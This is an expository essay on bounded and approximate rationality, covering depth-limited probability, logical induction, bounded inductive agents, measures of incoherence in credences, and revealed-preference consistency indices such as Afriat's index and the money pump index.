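*A Logic-based Tractable Approximation of Probability* (Baldi and Hosni 2022) limits a more familiar kind of reasoning. At depth 0, an agent makes only inferences that require no new suppositions, such as inferring Q from "P or Q" and "not P". At depth 1, the agent may also suppose a claim is true, then suppose it is false, and keep whatever follows in both cases. Each further level allows another such split within each case. The paper's example is a version of Hoek's puzzle about who is looking at whom, with Anne in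 Kate's place. It has depth 1 because solving it takes one split, on whether Anne is married.

Peirce's law also has depth 1. If p is true, the law is true because its consequent is p. If p is false, then "p → q" is true, so "(p → q) → p" is false and the law is again true. If the logic student splits on p, a depth-1 standard therefore requires her to be certain of the law before she draws her truth table. Under Hacking's test, she need not be certain until she has finished the table.

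Baldi and Hosni extend this to credences, starting with the probabilities that the agent's information supplies directly. The agent's degree of belief in a claim is the total probability of the cases from which the claim follows at depth 0. In Ellsberg's urn, the agent knows that a third of the balls are red and that the rest are black or yellow.

| Claim | Belief at depth 0 | Belief at depth 1 |
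|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Black | 0 | 1/3 |
| Yellow | 0 | 1/3 |

The zeros at depth 0 reflect a lack of information, since belief in "not black" is only 1/3. At depth 1, the agent supposes that a ball from the second group is black, then that it isn't, and divides the 2/3 between the two cases. An equal division is natural but not required. The depth-1 beliefs obey the probability axioms. With n basic claims, n levels of splitting can settle everything, and Baldi and Hosni prove that any probability function can arise this way.

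The walker with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain fails even at depth 0. No consistent case supports both claims, so the two beliefs cannot total more than 1. Beliefs of 0.3 and 0.3 pass at depth 0, since the agent may have no information about the remaining 0.4, but they fail once the agent splits on rain. These results seem right, but others are odd. An agent that uses its single split on rain fully believes "it will rain or it won't", but if it knows nothing about a coin, its belief in "the coin will land heads or it won't" remains 0.

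For any fixed depth, a computer can check in polynomial time whether depth-limited beliefs fit a set of constraints, if it makes the same splits for every piece of starting information and splits only on parts of the claims involved. But the power in that polynomial rises quickly with depth. With 20 candidate claims to split on, the bound on the number of arrangements to try is:

| Depth | Cases from each starting point | Arrangements of splits |
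|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 8,000 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.28 billion |
| 4 | 16 | about 3.3 × 10¹⁹ |

Baldi and Hosni describe their algorithms as essentially brute force and hope for better ones. They also leave open what depth is adequate for a given use. The table suggests that an agent using their present method would have to stop at depth two or three.

### Prices that no efficient trader can beat

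*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) judges a reasoner by its whole history. Every day the reasoner posts a price between 0 and 1 for each claim, which is its credence, and has to buy or sell shares at that price. A share pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. A slow process publishes more theorems over time. A trader is a program that chooses each day's trades after seeing the prices. It is efficient if its running time on day n is polynomial in n.

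"Logical Induction" defines exploitation by valuing a trader's holdings each day in every case that elementary logic allows, given the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the reasoner if these values never fall below some fixed floor but rise without limit. A logical inductor is a reasoner that no efficient trader exploits.

Suppose a reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day, each worth $1 if the claim is true. If a proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5 and then gains 50 cents a day forever. A trader can also profit from claims that nobody will ever settle. If "A or B" is a theorem but neither A nor B can be proved or refuted, ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents cost $5 and are worth at least $10.

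Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm for setting the prices:

1. List all the efficient traders, and let one more join each day.
2. Scale down any trade that could take a trader beyond its budget.
3. Add all the trades together, giving traders further down the list much less weight, so that the total possible loss is finite.
4. Find prices at which the combined trade gains almost nothing whatever is true, with an allowance that shrinks fast enough for the total gain to stay finite.

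If any one trader could exploit the reasoner, the combination could too. The fourth step prevents this, so no efficient trader can.

The fourth step requires traders to respond continuously to prices. A trader that buys a claim at a low price and sells it at a high one must then do neither at some price in between. Without this rule, the claim "the price of this claim is below 50 cents" would have no stable price. A trader could buy it whenever the price was below 50 cents, sell it whenever it wasn't, and profit either way.

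In the limit, the reasoner's credences converge and become fully coherent. If the price of a claim kept swinging between 0.4 and 0.6, a trader could keep buying low and selling high forever. If the credence in a theorem settled at 0.9, a trader could wait for the proof and then make 10 cents a day.

The reasoner also learns patterns before anyone proves the individual cases. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. The claim that it does so on input n is easy to write down, but proving it may take far longer than n days. Even so, the reasoner's credence in the nth claim on day n approaches 1 as n grows. For a series of digits of pi that are too remote for efficient traders to predict, its credence that the next one is a 7 approaches 0.1, the credence of the sensible person in Savage's example.

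None of this restricts the reasoner's credences on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days yields another logical inductor. A logical inductor could therefore have credence 0.9 in both a conjecture and its negation for the first million days.

No one can calculate in general how long the improvement will take, either. Suppose a program could give, for any claim and any level below 1, such as 0.99, a deadline after which the claim's price would stay above that level if the claim were a theorem. We could then test any claim by searching for a proof while checking its price against the deadlines. If the claim is a theorem, the search finds a proof. If it isn't, its price settles below 1, so we eventually find it below some level whose deadline has passed. This procedure would decide what can be proved in arithmetic,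 which no program can do.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* adds that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task needs and sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do. Logical induction proves that a computable reasoner can have all these good properties in the long run, but it helps little in judging someone's credences today.

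### From prices to choices

A logical inductor assigns credences but doesn't make decisions. Using its credences to maximise expected utility is not straightforward because it requires estimates of what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids the need for these estimates by judging an agent only on the rewards it actually gets.

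Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. In each round it picks an option, estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then receives the reward. A hypothesis is a rule that recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent has to meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates do not exceed its rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have followed its advice often enough to find it unreliable. Over those tests, the rewards must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

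Suppose that in each round the agent can take either a known reward x or the value of a remote binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1. One hypothesis always recommends x and promises x. The reward always equals that promise, so the agent can't keep estimating less than x. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, their average value is 0.5, which exceeds the promise, so the agent can't keep estimating less than 0.49. Other hypotheses can promise amounts ever closer to 0.5, so the agent's estimate has to approach at least the larger of x and 0.5. The first condition requires its average reward to match its estimates. It must therefore learn to take x when x is above 0.5 and the digit when x is below 0.5, except in a vanishing share of rounds.

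The theory also covers choices whose payoffs depend on a prediction of what the agent will choose. Suppose one option pays 0.5, while another pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew what each option paid would know which one it was about to choose, and would then prefer the other because it paid more, so no logically omniscient agent can maximise its reward. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent learns that the second option pays 0 whenever the agent takes it, and settles on the first, which pays 0.5.

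An auction produces such an agent. In each round, every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance every round. Any one hypothesis's allowances add up without limit, so a rejected hypothesis can always be tested again, but the total allowance per round across all hypotheses shrinks to zero.

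If in each round at least one option has a guaranteed reward that is easy to calculate, the agent's average reward is at least the average guarantee in the long run. Oesterheld and colleagues describe this as protection against schemes for extracting money, but it takes effect only in the limit. In one version of the auction, the hypothesis in position i on the list receives an allowance of 1/(n × i²) in round n. Suppose following the first hypothesis earns the 0.5 it promises, while following the tenth would earn 0.9. The tenth cannot bid above 0.5 until its allowances total more than 0.5, which takes about 3 × 10²¹ rounds. Moving it up the list would shorten the wait but would delay some other hypothesis.

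Even the long-run guarantee covers only averages. An agent could give up a guaranteed reward of 0.5 in every round whose number is a perfect square. After a million rounds it would have lost 500, or 0.0005 a round. The criterion allows this because the average loss keeps falling towards zero, even though the total loss grows without limit. Logical induction is stricter about such errors in prices, because an efficient trader could trade only on those days and gain without limit.

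### How strong the tester should be

A limit on computing time cannot by itself determine whether a limited reasoner could have found the loss in a single bet. For any one digit of pi, there is a very fast program that prints the right answer because the answer is written into it, so a trader with that digit built in counts as efficient. If a standard forbade such traders from making any profit, the reasoner would have to know the digit. Logical induction therefore has to tolerate finite losses, and "efficient" is a meaningful restriction only for an endless series of bets.

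Polynomial time is also a matter of convenience. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter statement of logical induction, says that it isn't crucial to the definition. A tighter limit would allow a faster reasoner that misses more. A limit of n¹⁰⁰ steps is still polynomial, but it allows 10¹⁰⁰ steps on day 10. These limits also don't match what people find hard, since most people struggle to divide 1 by 17 and a computer does it instantly.

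The choice of tester affects whether the agent is safe. Hacking argued that a sure loss nobody can detect does the bettor no harm, but a stronger opponent may detect a loss that a weaker one misses. Suppose that on day n the reasoner assigns a credence to the claim that the digit of pi in position 2ⁿ is a 7. If efficient traders can't predict these digits, its credences will approach 0.1. A slower trader could make unlimited gains by working out each digit, buying or selling one share accordingly, and waiting for the proof before trading again. Someone who wants protection needs a standard based on the strongest likely opponent, even if that opponent is far more powerful than the agent.

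Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an agent can't meet their standard against every hypothesis that runs within the agent's own time limit, although testers with the same computing power would seem fairer for criticizing it. If it could, one of those hypotheses could compute what the agent was about to do, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. Whenever the agent had at least two options and estimated a reward below 1, it would reject this hypothesis without testing it, and so would never have grounds for the rejection. The testers must therefore always be weaker than the agent, but the gap can be small, because the auction that Oesterheld and colleagues construct needs only slightly more time than the hypotheses it tests.

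Full coherence depends only on an agent's credences, but under a limited standard the same credences can pass at depth 1 and fail at depth 2. If the limit follows the agent's computing power, giving the agent a faster computer can make it irrational even though its credences haven't changed. This is a real drawback for anyone who wants rationality to consist only in how attitudes fit together. It is easier to accept if the aim is to judge how well the agent uses the resources it has.

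Someone with a list of an agent's present credences can immediately apply a depth limit or look for sums of squares. Under logical induction and Oesterheld and colleagues' theory, no finite record, however bad, is enough to show that an agent is irrational, because the agent might do better in future. This is true even of the walker who has had credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain every day for years.

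## Measuring how far beliefs and choices are from coherence

The walker with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain is incoherent, and so is someone with credence 0.99 in each. The tests described so far are pass-or-fail, so they don't distinguish the two, although the second is plainly worse. A degree of incoherence is a number that measures how far credences or choices are from meeting a coherence standard. Nobody meets the full standard, so a modeller needs such a number to distinguish people who nearly fit decision theory from people who don't fit it at all.

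In 1996 the philosopher Lyle Zynda compared coherence to the specification for a cylindrical machine part. No lathe cuts a perfect cylinder, but a machinist can still use the specification to judge which parts are better, because parts closer to it fit better into the machine. For the comparison to hold, we need a way to measure closeness to coherence and a reason to think that closer credences work better.

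Zynda's measure depends on which of an agent's credences are jointly coherent. Suppose one person has credence 0.501 in heads and 0.501 in tails for each of a hundred coins. Another has credence 0.99 in heads and 0.99 in tails for one coin, and 0.5 in each for the rest. By this measure the second person is closer to coherence, because nearly all of that person's credences are jointly coherent. Zynda accepted that the first person is numerically closer, and most later work measures numerical closeness.

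### Sure loss and the size of the bets

The Dutch book on the weather costs the walker 0.20. That loss alone cannot measure the walker's incoherence, because doubling the bets doubles the loss without changing the credences. *Measures of incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2002) therefore divides the loss by the size of the bets.

Each bet is sized separately before the bets are combined. If the two weather bets were treated as one package, the most the walker could lose would be 0.20, which is also the sure loss, so the ratio would be 1. The ratio would also be 1 for someone with credences of 0.51 and 0.51, so it would not show which of them is further from coherence.

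A single bet has three natural sizes. For the walker's bet on rain, the stake is 1, the most the walker can lose is 0.60, and the most the bookmaker can lose is 0.40. To combine several bets, one can add their sizes or take the largest. Schervish and colleagues list conditions that any reasonable way of combining should meet, for example that a bigger bet never reduces the total size, and find that these two are the extremes of what the conditions allow. The degree of incoherence is the highest ratio that a bookmaker can reach by varying the stakes. For the walker, equal stakes are always best:

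| Size of each bet | Sure loss divided by the sum | Sure loss divided by the largest |
|---|---|---|
| Stake | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Most the walker can lose | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Most the bookmaker can lose | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The choice matters more in other cases. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.01 in a contradiction and pays 0.01 for a bet on it. They are certain to lose the most they can lose, so the ratio is 1. The ratio would also be 1 with a credence of 0.5, but it would drop to 0 with a credence of 0. Dividing by the bookmaker's possible loss instead means dividing by zero, because the bookmaker cannot lose. Dividing by the stake gives 0.01 for a credence of 0.01 and 0.5 for a credence of 0.5, which seems right. The two measures that use the stake are therefore better, though Schervish and colleagues admit that they have found no practical meaning for that way of sizing a bet, whereas the other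 two ways correspond to deposits that would cover the bet.

These measures also apply to people who never state a credence. Schervish and colleagues consider a statistician deciding from one noisy measurement whether a quantity is 0 or 1, who always limits the chance of wrongly rejecting 0 to 5%. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, this rule is best only for someone whose prior credence in 0 is 0.76 when the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1, and 0.67 when it has a standard deviation of 2. An instrument's precision is no evidence about the quantity, so switching instruments gives the statistician no reason to change credence. A bookmaker who trades testing rules with the statistician can exploit the difference, and at worst the statistician loses about 8% of the total at risk, about half the walker's one sixth.

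### Distance to the nearest coherent credences

One can also ask how far an agent's credences are from the nearest coherent ones. Jackson, in *Settling the Unsettled*, reviews Julia Staffel's book *Unsettled Thoughts*, which considers four kinds of distance. Three of them are easy to compute for the walker, for whom 0.5 and 0.5 is a nearest coherent pair on each:

| Kind of distance | Walker's distance |
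|---|---|
| Sum of the differences | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.20 |
| Straight line | √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14 |
| Largest single difference | 0.10 |

The fourth, Kullback–Leibler divergence, uses logarithms.

Two of these numbers also appeared as betting losses, and a result in Nascimento (2023), *Bounded arbitrage and nearly rational behavior*, explains why. Suppose the largest stake in any set of bets is 1. Then no set guarantees a gain of more than ε if and only if the prices are within ε of coherent prices, measured by the sum of the differences. The main theorem covers prices that add up to 1, and an older result that Nascimento cites extends it to cases like the walker's.

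One half of the proof is simple. At the coherent prices of 0.5 and 0.5, a bookmaker cannot be certain of a profit. If the walker's prices differ from these by a total of 0.20 and each stake is at most 1, the bookmaker gains at most 0.20 more than at the coherent prices, so the sure profit is at most 0.20. The other half uses a separating surface, as the argument for Pettigrew's requirement did. If the stakes instead sum to 1, the same reasoning shows that the highest sure loss equals the largest single difference.

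Betting measures and distance measures therefore disagree only when they don't form such a pair, but the disagreements can be large. For example, one person might have credence 0.6 in both heads and tails for one coin and 0.5 in both for ninety-nine others, while another has 0.59 in both for all hundred coins.

| | One coin at 0.6 | A hundred coins at 0.59 |
|---|---|---|
| Sure loss divided by the sum of stakes | 0.10 | 0.09 |
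| Sure loss divided by the largest stake | 0.20 | 18 |
| Sum of the differences | 0.20 | 18 |
| Largest single difference | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The second person is more coherent on the measure that divides by the sum of stakes. A bookmaker who wants the best return on the amount staked bets only on the worst fault, so the other faults don't affect the score. Staffel calls this swamping and sees it as a reason to use another measure, since someone could correct ninety-nine of a hundred faults without improving their score.

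That is a good reason if we want to judge all of a person's credences. But the total tends to grow with the number of opinions, so someone who has never thought about most of the coins will score better than someone who has thought about all of them just as carelessly. An average per opinion would be fairer for comparing people with different numbers of opinions.

### Steps that help whatever happens

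A lower measure of incoherence is worth having only if it brings some benefit. Staffel contrasts getting a dream job, where coming second is worth nothing, with learning a language, where every step towards fluency is a benefit. If coherence were like getting the job, people who can never be fully coherent would gain nothing by becoming more coherent.

De Bona and Staffel (2017), in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, show that certain ways of becoming less incoherent always make credences more accurate. The walker's case illustrates how. On the squared measure of accuracy, also called the Brier score, lower scores are better. The walker moves in a straight line towards 0.5 and 0.5:

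| Credences in rain and no rain | Sure loss on two bets with stake 1 | Brier score if it rains | Brier score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.520 | 0.520 |
| 0.55 and 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Every step reduces the sure loss and improves accuracy in both kinds of weather. For other measures of accuracy, the agent has to use a matching measure of distance to find the nearest coherent credences. De Bona and Staffel's proof also assumes that inaccuracy is convex, meaning each further step away from the truth adds at least as much inaccuracy as the one before.

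The two benefits are compatible because moving halfway in a straight line towards *any* coherent credences reduces both stake-based measures by at least half. An agent can therefore choose a direction that improves accuracy, and its sure loss will also fall.

The direction does matter for accuracy. Suppose the walker adopts credences of 0.9 in rain and 0.15 in no rain. The sure loss falls from 0.20 to 0.05, so the walker is more coherent. But if the day is dry, the walker is also much less accurate, with a Brier score of 1.53 instead of 0.52.

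### A coin with a known bias

Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, accepts the argument about accuracy but objects to treating sure loss as a measure of practical value. His example is Joshua, who knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads. Joshua has credence 0.2 in heads, as he should, but also 0.2 in tails. The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5, but the evidence supports 0.2 and 0.8. Joshua could move halfway towards either pair:

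| Credences in heads and tails | Sure loss divided by the sum of stakes | Brier score on heads | Brier score on tails | Expected score, using the known chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 0.35 and 0.35, towards the nearest pair | 0.15 | 0.545 | 0.545 | 0.545 |
| 0.2 and 0.5, towards the known chances | 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.41 |

The sure loss is the same after either move. Moving towards the nearest pair guarantees an improvement, but moving towards the chances, which Joshua knows, has a much better expected result.

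The difference also affects what he does. Suppose one option pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, and another pays −1 on heads and 6 on tails. Given the chances, the first has an expected utility of 3.8 and the second 4.6. If he decides by his credence in heads, he should take the second option whenever that credence is below one third. At 0.2 he correctly chooses the second. At 0.35 he chooses the first and gives up 0.8 in expected utility, although he has halved his sure loss.

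Konek's point doesn't depend on how Joshua gets his credences. Credences of 0.2 and 0.794 allow a small Dutch book, while 0.5 and 0.5 allow none. Yet judged by the known chances, the first pair does at least as well as the second in every choice between two bets on the coin, and better in some. A conspiracy theorist and an excellent forecaster can both be coherent, so that neither faces a sure loss, but nobody would think their credences equally useful.

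Konek proposes measuring practical value by how far an agent's choices fall short of the best available ones. Suppose someone has to choose between one option that is better if it rains and another that is better if it doesn't. There is some threshold t such that they choose the first when their credence in rain is above t. We can scale the utilities so that a wrong choice costs 1 − t if it rains and t if it doesn't. Someone with credence 0.6 in rain makes the wrong choice on a rainy day only if the threshold is above 0.6. If all thresholds from 0 to 1 are equally likely, the average cost is

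0.4² / 2 = 0.08,

and on a dry day it is 0.6² / 2 = 0.18. These are exactly half the squared errors. The Brier score therefore measures practical value as well as accuracy, given those assumptions about the decisions the agent will face. If some thresholds are more likely than others, a different score measures practical value.

This lets Konek restore Staffel's conclusion with a better measure. If the score for accuracy and the score for practical value are similar enough, some step towards coherence is guaranteed to improve both. The logarithmic and spherical scores, two standard alternatives to the Brier score, are not always similar enough. For someone with credence 0.9 in a claim and 0.2 in its negation, no step towards coherence is guaranteed to improve both. Konek gives no full argument that a real agent's two scores must be similar, and proves the result only for credences in one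 claim and its negation.

The objection to sure loss as a measure seems right, even without a complete replacement. Sure loss depends only on how an agent's credences fit together, but good decisions also require credences that fit the evidence. Staffel says that the theory evaluates credences and isn't meant to tell people how to change them, which Jackson finds disappointing in a book about non-ideal thinkers. That reply answers the charge that Staffel gives Joshua bad advice, but not the problem raised by comparing credences of (0.2, 0.794) with credences of (0.5, 0.5), because that problem concerns evaluation.

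### Accuracy that an agent could have had for free

De Bona and Staffel's argument also leaves most comparisons unexplained, because it compares an agent only with versions of itself on the direct path to coherence. The walker has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. Suppose a neighbour has credence 0.9 in rain and 0.15 in no rain. The neighbour is less incoherent but, if the day is dry, far less accurate. The argument doesn't explain in what sense the neighbour's credences are better.

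On De Bona and Staffel's measures, an agent's degree of incoherence equals the largest improvement in accuracy that some other credences would guarantee. With the Brier score, this is the squared distance to the nearest coherent pair. For the walker, that is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, which matches the drop in Brier score from 0.52 to 0.50. The neighbour's nearest coherent pair is 0.875 and 0.125, so the squared distance is 0.025² + 0.025² = 0.00125. Adopting those credences would improve the neighbour's score by 0.00125 in either kind of weather, and no other credences would guarantee a larger improvement.

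The neighbour therefore misses out on less guaranteed accuracy than the walker. To conclude that the neighbour's credences are better, we need a further principle, Graded Accuracy Dominance. On this principle, credences are in some sense better when the largest guaranteed gain in accuracy from switching to other credences is smaller. An analogy with money gives the principle some support. Someone who takes one option when another would pay at least £90 more in every case seems to have made a worse mistake than someone who passes up a guaranteed £1, even if the first person ends up richer.

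But the analogy supports only a judgement about the size of the mistake. A shopper who buys a good coat but forgets to use a £20 voucher has wasted more than one who uses every voucher on a coat that falls apart, but has still made the better purchase. Graded Accuracy Dominance is plausible if "better in some sense" means "less wasteful", but it gives no reason to trust the neighbour's forecast over the walker's.

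### Purchases that no ranking explains

Economists face a similar problem with choices. Suppose a buyer purchases four apples and one loaf in a week when apples cost 2 and loaves cost 1, then one apple and four loaves in a week when apples cost 1 and loaves cost 2. The buyer spends 9 each week but could have bought the other week's bundle for 6. If choosing a bundle over a cheaper one shows that the buyer prefers it, the buyer prefers each bundle to the other.

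The generalized axiom of revealed preference rules this out. It is strong acyclicity applied to purchases, and it forbids any cycle of bundles in which the buyer could always have afforded the next bundle when buying the current one, and at least once could have bought the next for less than they spent. Sydney Afriat proved that purchases satisfy the axiom exactly when some continuous utility function that always increases with more goods fits them all. Like the probability axioms, this axiom is either satisfied or violated, so economists have proposed several measures of how badly a buyer violates it.

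Afriat's efficiency index is the fraction of each budget left after shrinking every budget by the same proportion, just until the conflict disappears. The buyer's two choices stop conflicting when the 9 they spent each week counts as only 6, so the index is 6/9, or two thirds. A consistent buyer has an index of 1. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) calls the index by far the most widely used and interprets it as a measure of cost inefficiency. On this reading, the buyer could have done as well with up to a third less money.

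*The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) proposed the money pump index. An imaginary trader buys each bundle in the week when it costs 6 and sells it to the buyer in the week when the buyer will pay 9. The trader gains 3 on each of the two bundles, or 6 in total. The buyer spends 18, so the index is 6/18, or one third. The paper uses this profit only as a measure and doesn't suggest that such traders exist.

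*A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* traces this literature back to Afriat's proposal of 1973 and describes several rivals, including the one that Houtman and Maks put forward in 1985. Four measures of the same two purchases give different numbers:

| Index | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Afriat's | Largest share of each budget at which no conflict remains | 2/3 |
| Money pump | Trader's profit as a share of spending | 1/3 |
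| Houtman–Maks | Largest share of the choices that are consistent with one another | 1/2 |
| Minimum cost | Cheapest way to disregard some preferences so that no circle remains, as a share of spending | 1/6 |

Here Afriat's index and the money pump index both put the inconsistency at a third of the money spent, because both choices conflict to the same degree. The two indices can also give very different results. Echenique and colleagues describe a circle of three purchases, and with one choice of numbers the buyer spends 0.10, 0.10 and 1. In the first two purchases, the next bundle in the circle would have cost exactly as much. In the third, it would have cost only 0.01. The trader's profit is 0.99 out of a total of 1.20, so the money pump index is 0.825. But shrinking the budgets even slightly makes the next bundle unaffordable in the first two purchases, which breaks the circle, so Afriat's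 index is 1, the score of a perfectly consistent buyer.

Afriat's index shows that a tiny mistake in one purchase would explain the whole circle, so a modeller could reasonably describe this buyer with a utility function. The money pump index is more useful to someone who wants to protect the buyer from traders.

However, a trader's profit doesn't always indicate inconsistency. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) measures the total money a trader could extract, including from violations of a condition stronger than the generalized axiom. Suppose a family buys one loaf at a price of 1 and, after a pay rise, three loaves at a price of 2. A trader could buy three loaves at 1 and sell them at 2, gaining 3, then buy one at 2 and sell it at 1, losing 1. The trader gains 2 overall, even though the family's choices are consistent. A measure like this is appropriate only if a unit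 of money is worth the same to the buyer on each occasion.

The money pump index is also hard to compute for long records. Echenique and colleagues take the mean or median over all the circles in a buyer's purchases, but 26 purchases can form about 4.4 × 10²⁵ circles. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues, in a comment with the same title, showed that computing the exact mean or median is hard in general. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, samples small sets of circles from which one can construct all the others, and corrects for how often each circle is sampled. In his example, three purchases contain three conflicting circles, with indices of 25%, 12.5% and 20%, and the correct weighting recovers their true mean of 19.2%.

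### Scores from shops and experiments

Echenique and colleagues applied their index to two years of food purchases by 494 American households. Of these, 396 violated the axiom at least once. Most violations were small, with an index centred on about 6% of food spending, or roughly $12.80 of the average $213 a month. Violations were more severe among poorer, older, less educated and smaller households. Kader's estimates for the same 396 households are close to the original figures, which used only circles of up to four purchases.

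Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, compared the same people in two settings. They had two years of meat and vegetable purchase records for 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain. They also asked these customers to divide 100 tokens between two accounts, 22 times. Only one account would pay out, and each was equally likely to be the one that did. The value of a token in each account varied from decision to decision.

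| | Token decisions | Supermarket |
|---|---|---|
| People with no violations | 28.2% | 15.5% |
| Mean of Afriat's index | 0.941 | 0.946 |
| Simulated random choosers with an index above 0.9 | 1.5% | 6.2% |

The averages are almost the same, and other studies that Chen and colleagues cite report averages between 0.88 and 0.99. But a person's score in one setting did not predict their score in the other. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two settings ranked everyone in the same order, was close to zero on all four indices in the earlier table.

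A second experiment, with 302 other customers, found moderate or weak correlations in consistency across three kinds of token or shopping decision: 0.41 between decisions about risk and about sharing with a stranger, 0.31 between risk and food, and 0.25 between sharing and food. Within the supermarket, the correlations between different periods were only 0.11 to 0.19. These figures are evidence against treating consistency as a single trait. A modeller who wants to know whether decision theory fits a person's grocery shopping has to examine that person's grocery purchases.

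### Choices that vary from one occasion to the next

The indices so far assume that a person has one ranking and sometimes departs from it. In another model, the person picks a ranking at random on each occasion and chooses the best option according to it. Under this model, someone who takes tea half the time and coffee half the time can be perfectly consistent.

This model has its own version of a Dutch book. Suppose a café customer picks coffee over tea 50% of the time, but picks tea 60% of the time when juice is also available. No single ranking can put coffee above tea and also rank tea first among the three. If each choice follows a ranking, the two percentages can therefore total at most 100%. They total 110%, so no random mixture of rankings fits the customer's choices.

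Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter showed that a person's choice frequencies fit some mixture of rankings if and only if no such excess exists for any list of choices. Nascimento applies the link between sure gains and distance to this case and concludes that if every excess is small relative to the weight placed on the individual choices, some mixture of rankings comes close to the person's frequencies. A modeller therefore has reason to describe a slightly inconsistent person with a consistent model and a small error term, because a small violation of McFadden and Richter's condition always means a small departure from the model.

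### Looking for a threshold

The same coherence score can mean different things in different settings, so a fixed cutoff, such as an Afriat index of at least 0.9 for purchases, doesn't reliably show that an agent is rational enough. Chen and colleagues also used a test that keeps each person's budgets fixed and shuffles their spending shares across occasions. They count someone as an approximate utility maximiser if fewer than 5% of the shuffled versions are more consistent than the person's actual choices. In the token decisions 77% of people qualified, compared with only 23% in the supermarket, although the average indices were 0.941 and 0.946.

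The shuffling test is better than a fixed score because it accounts for how hard the prices made it to choose consistently. But a sensible shopper who spends nearly the same share of the budget on meat every month may fail it, because shuffling nearly equal shares changes little.

Echenique and colleagues use another statistical threshold. They test whether errors in the recorded prices could explain a household's violations, and conclude that such errors could explain the violations in their data. But they note that their test rejects rationality less often than it should. A household that passes may be consistent, or its records may be too poor to reveal its inconsistency.

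A perfect score doesn't guarantee good choices either. Suppose someone in the token experiment always puts every token in the left account, even when tokens are worth twice as much in the right one. A utility function with nearly all its weight on the left account and a tiny weight on the right fits these choices and meets Afriat's conditions, so the index is 1. But both accounts are equally likely to pay, so this person often accepts half the prize for the same chance of winning.

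Thresholds for credences face the problem of the remote digit of pi. If only logically possible cases count, someone who gives credence 0.1 to each of the digit's ten possible values has a sure loss of 0.90 for a stake of 1, nine times the walker's score of 0.10. Any threshold that admitted the walker could still exclude the person guessing at pi, who is more sensible. The remedy is to measure the distance to credences that are coherent given the agent's personal possibilities. The person guessing at pi then scores 0, and the walker still scores 0.10, provided that the walker has ruled out its both raining and not raining.

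Even with the right list of cases, how much incoherence is acceptable depends on the decision, because a tiny amount can change the prediction in one decision while a much larger amount leaves it unchanged in another. In the original umbrella example, credences of 0.501 and 0.501 give a sure loss of 0.002. Taking the umbrella is worth 5, and leaving it is worth 4.99 or 5.01 depending on which credence the modeller starts from, so the predicted choice depends on that starting point too. In the version where a dry day without the umbrella is worth 20, credences of 0.7 and 0.7 give a sure loss of 0.40, but leaving the umbrella is worth 6 or 14. Both are more than 5, so the modeller predicts that the agent will leave it either way.

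## Choosing an action when degrees of belief do not add up

A modeller who calculates one of the walker's credences from the other ignores half of what the walker believes. The walker has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, and must use both to decide whether to take the umbrella. In the original example, leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6. Taking it gives 5 whatever the weather, so it seems to be worth 5. But if the walker counts staying dry on a wet day and staying dry on a fine day as separate outcomes, taking it is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.6 × 5 = 6. Whether the walker should leave the umbrella or be indifferent therefore depends on how the outcomes are counted.

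### How the grouping of outcomes changes the answer

To calculate expected utility, an agent multiplies the payoff in each group of cases by its credence in that group, then adds the results. If the agent is coherent, splitting a group doesn't change the total, because its credences in the parts add up to its credence in the whole. If the agent is incoherent, the total may change depending on how the cases are grouped.

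This is why Hedden's incoherent bettor could turn down the usual Dutch book. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2014) points out that someone with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain values a $10 bet on rain at $6. But if they value a certain $5.50 by considering rain and no rain separately and adding the results, they get 0.6 × $5.50 + 0.6 × $5.50 = $6.60, so they should not pay $5.50 for the bet.

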